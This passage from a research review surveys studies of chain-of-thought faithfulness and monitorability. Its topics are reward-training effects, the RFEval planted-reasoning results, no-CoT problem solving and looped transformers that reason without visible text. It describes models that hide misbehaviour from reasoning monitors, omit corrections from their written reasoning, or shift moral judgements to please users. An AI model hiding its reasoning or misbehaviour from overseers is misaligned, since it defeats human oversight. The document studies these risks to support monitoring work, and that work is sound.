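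Basu and Chakraborty then tried to train a model to depend more on its reasoning steps. During reinforcement learning, they removed a random step and rewarded the model if its answer changed. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 GSM8K problems, this took 4.8 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for rewarding correct answers alone. The average reward was higher, at −0.141 instead of −0.343. But they describe that reward as a measure of task performance, so it doesn't show that the model came to depend more on its steps. A model could also earn the reward for a changed answer by giving a wrong answer whenever a step is missing.

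Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ before reading the reasoning $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the reasoning narrows them to two equally likely answers, 1 bit remains, so the reasoning has provided 1 bit of information about the output.

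Bakker and Anwar tested this training method, which needs no human labels, on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. The reasoning improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

This is promising for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do, but reasoning can predict an answer without explaining how the model reached it. Reasoning that states the answer early, for example, is highly informative about the output, whatever produced that answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues raise a related concern that forcing the text alone to determine the answer from the start may produce reasoning that does little more than reveal the answer.

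### The effect of rewarding correct answers

Developers train most reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This could make the written reasoning more faithful, because only steps that help with the answer lead to more reward. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text describes what the model did, so this training could also make the reasoning less faithful.

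Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found a substantial loss. They assembled 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and had OpenAI's o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning for each one. They put this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful on a problem only if it met three conditions:

- without the planted text, its reasoning and answer supported the same conclusion
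- with the planted text, they did so too, or the model identified what had made it change course
- the planted text changed the conclusion of its further reasoning or its final answer

Twelve open reasoning models failed on 49.7% of the problems overall. Han, Lee and Do studied the effect of training by comparing versions of two models that differed mainly in the training they received after learning to continue text.

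| Training after the initial stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Example solutions | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | – |
| Example solutions, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after training on example solutions lowered the score by 13.7 points in one model family and 10.5 in the other. The rewards depended mostly on the format and whether the answer was correct. But reinforcement learning without the example solutions hardly changed MiMo's score, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always lower it.

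The scoring also counts some good behaviour as a failure. Suppose a model normally answers 4 to the juggler problem, and the planted text contains an argument for 8. The model passes if it follows the argument and answers 8, and fails if it answers 4 without comment, which is reasonable because the text no longer explains the answer. But under the third condition, it also fails if it explains what is wrong with the argument and then answers 4. Training a model to catch mistakes could therefore lower its score.

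This probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Across the 12 models, the most common failure was an unexplained contradiction after the planted text, not a lack of influence, but the models seldom contradicted themselves without planted text. So the results show that models often correct a mistake without saying so, which leaves a gap in the written reasoning, but they don't show that half of ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

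Two other papers support the concern. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that those answers depend on the written steps or that a reader can check the steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that such rewards led small models to write more unfaithful steps, even when their answers were correct. Its main tests used questions about supplied texts, where faithfulness largely means consistency with the text.

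The evidence on the other side mostly comes from different measures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a second model, the monitor, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. Over two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might have a different effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also argues that rewarding checkable answers can improve monitorability, and the disclosure rates Chen and colleagues measured rose modestly before levelling off.

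Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning makes o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depend on their written steps. Their argument is partly circular. Because Grok-4's developer hadn't disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, they classed it as trained without this kind of reinforcement learning based on how it behaved. They then used it as evidence that models without such training don't depend on their steps.

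These findings can all be true at once. A model may write more of what helps a monitor predict its behaviour and still correct a planted error without mentioning it. It seems clear that a reward for correct answers doesn't by itself guarantee faithful reasoning.

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text directly is riskier, because a penalised model can stop mentioning a behaviour but continue it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too.

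### Harder problems without written steps

A model's reasoning can also become less informative because the model no longer needs to write as much. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, examined what improves a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. They found that it improves as the base model, the version that has only learned to continue text, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

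$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The basic aim of this stage of training is to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid the effect while improving their models.

Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and calls on the leading companies to publish their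 own measurements.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any steps, using the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

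That is a large jump, but a student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that Astra recalls at once, so Astra isn't necessarily doing 40 minutes of human reasoning without writing it down. The figure shows which problems no longer require written steps, but it is weak evidence of how many operations the model performs in sequence.

It does weaken the argument that a model must be using its written steps if it can't solve the problem without them. For a problem that would take a student 20 minutes, this argument may have held for earlier models but no longer holds for Astra.

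AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

### Recurrent depth

Astra's design may be part of the reason for the jump. draganover cites a news report that it is a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes the text through each layer once for every token it produces. A looped transformer sends the activations through the same group of layers several times before it produces the token:

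$$h_{j+1} = F(h_j), \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, r - 1$$

Here $h_j$ denotes the activations after $j$ rounds, $F$ the group of layers, and $r$ the number of rounds. If the group has 20 layers and the model runs it four times, the activations go through 80 layers of computation, but the model stores parameters for only 20. These numbers are illustrative and are not Astra's actual dimensions.

In the juggler problem, such a model could calculate the number of golf balls, 8, in one round and halve it in the next, before writing a word. The loop carries intermediate results back to earlier layers, as written steps do, but leaves no text. It lets more dependent operations fit into one forward pass, so fewer problems need written steps. Some still do, because a fixed number of rounds limits how many such operations can fit.

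The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, which reports that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI means by this that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. This is narrower than faithfulness because it concerns only one kind of disclosure. The comparison also can't show how much the loop contributed, since a new model usually differs from earlier ones in its training as well.

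Wang, Low and colleagues' broader study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, which supports a role for design. Outside researchers have also said that Astra reasons less in visible text. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored Korbak and colleagues' paper, which had asked developers to report such changes.

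Some experimental designs let a model do all of its reasoning in its activations. The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will replace written reasoning.

### Is imperfect reasoning text still worth reading?

Korbak and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be valuable because it may reveal what a model is doing, even though it doesn't represent the whole process. On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write its reasoning down, even though it doesn't have to. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to use language from human writing.

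Neither reason guarantees that the written reasoning is complete. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that must write some of its reasoning may leave out another relevant part, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning. Finding a problem in the text is therefore stronger evidence than finding none. They also predicted that fewer tasks would require written steps as models learned to do more in their activations. AISI's measurements suggest that this is happening, so the first reason applies to fewer tasks, though it still holds for tasks too long to fit in a forward pass.

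In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

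The company also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully. The follow-up question helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it, so a model's direct answer about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for its reasoning text.

The benefit was uneven. Monitorability was very low on a test of whether models change their moral judgements to please the user. This fits Du and colleagues' result on similar questions.

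Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how much their models' reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when choosing a model's design or which version to release. But they think a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning steps if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

They make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full reasoning. Users could spot and report problems that the developer missed. But a company that publishes the reasoning has a reason to train it to look acceptable, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.
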